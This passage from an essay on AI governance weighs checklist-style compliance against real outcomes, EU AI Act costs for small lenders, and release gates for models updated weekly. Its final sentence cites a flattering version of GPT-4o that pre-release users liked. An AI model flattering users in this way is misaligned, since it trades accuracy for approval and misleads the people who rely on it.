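Critics of governance rules argue that organisations will complete the forms but neglect the hazards. New York's law gives this argument some support, since an employer can fully comply with it while using a tool that discriminates.

Similar surgical safety checklists have had very different results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced one. Ontario later required hospitals to report publicly on their use of checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found that deaths at 101 hospitals went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance. The earlier study had no comparison group, and some of its hospitals had more room to improve.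 Another plausible explanation is that teams in the first study received training and support, while some in Ontario filled in the form without doing the checks.

The objection therefore holds against rules that require only a document, but it is weaker against those that require a result, such as the lender's new rule that the risk committee must see the first payslip comparison before it approves a release.

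### The cost for small firms

Estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act vary widely. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes a much higher estimate to the Commission, €23,850 to €40,400 per system. Mills says this range applies to systems already subject to product-safety rules, and that compliance would cost more for other systems.

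Much of this cost does not depend on the firm's size. If a vendor passed the full €40,400 on to a single customer in one year, it would add about €0.67 to each application at the larger lender and more than €13 at the smaller one. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 postponement delayed the problem without solving it.

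Sharing the work is a better way to ease the burden on small firms than exempting them, which would leave their customers with less protection from the same faults. A vendor can spread the cost of testing over all its customers, and small lenders that use the same model and data supplier could pool their monitoring. The smaller lender needed six months of applications to detect the change in its approval rates. Six such lenders together would need one month, if the fault affected them all and privacy and competition law allowed them to share the figures.

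### Models that change every week

A committee that takes four weeks to review a release cannot keep up with a vendor that updates its model every week. Treating each stage as a kind of work rather than a period of time solves part of the problem. Several systems reviewed by Nirujan and colleagues use code to test every new version against the release conditions and block it if evidence is missing. Another applies stricter conditions, including human approval, only to riskier models. People can then concentrate on setting the limits and on changes that fall outside them.

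Automatic gates cannot make slow outcomes appear sooner. The lender's three-month effectiveness check uses 15,000 applications. Weekly updates would split these among 13 versions, and the standard error of the gap between the groups would be about 3.7 points for each version. That is too imprecise to distinguish the accepted gap of six points from the nine-point gap of a failed repair. A lender that makes two-year loans therefore has good reason to refuse weekly updates, even if the vendor can test them.

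Frequent releases can make evidence easier to obtain for products with quicker feedback. A company can give the new version to a random half of its users and keep the rest on the old one as a comparison group. The trial must measure harm as well as satisfaction, because the users who tried OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o before its release liked it.
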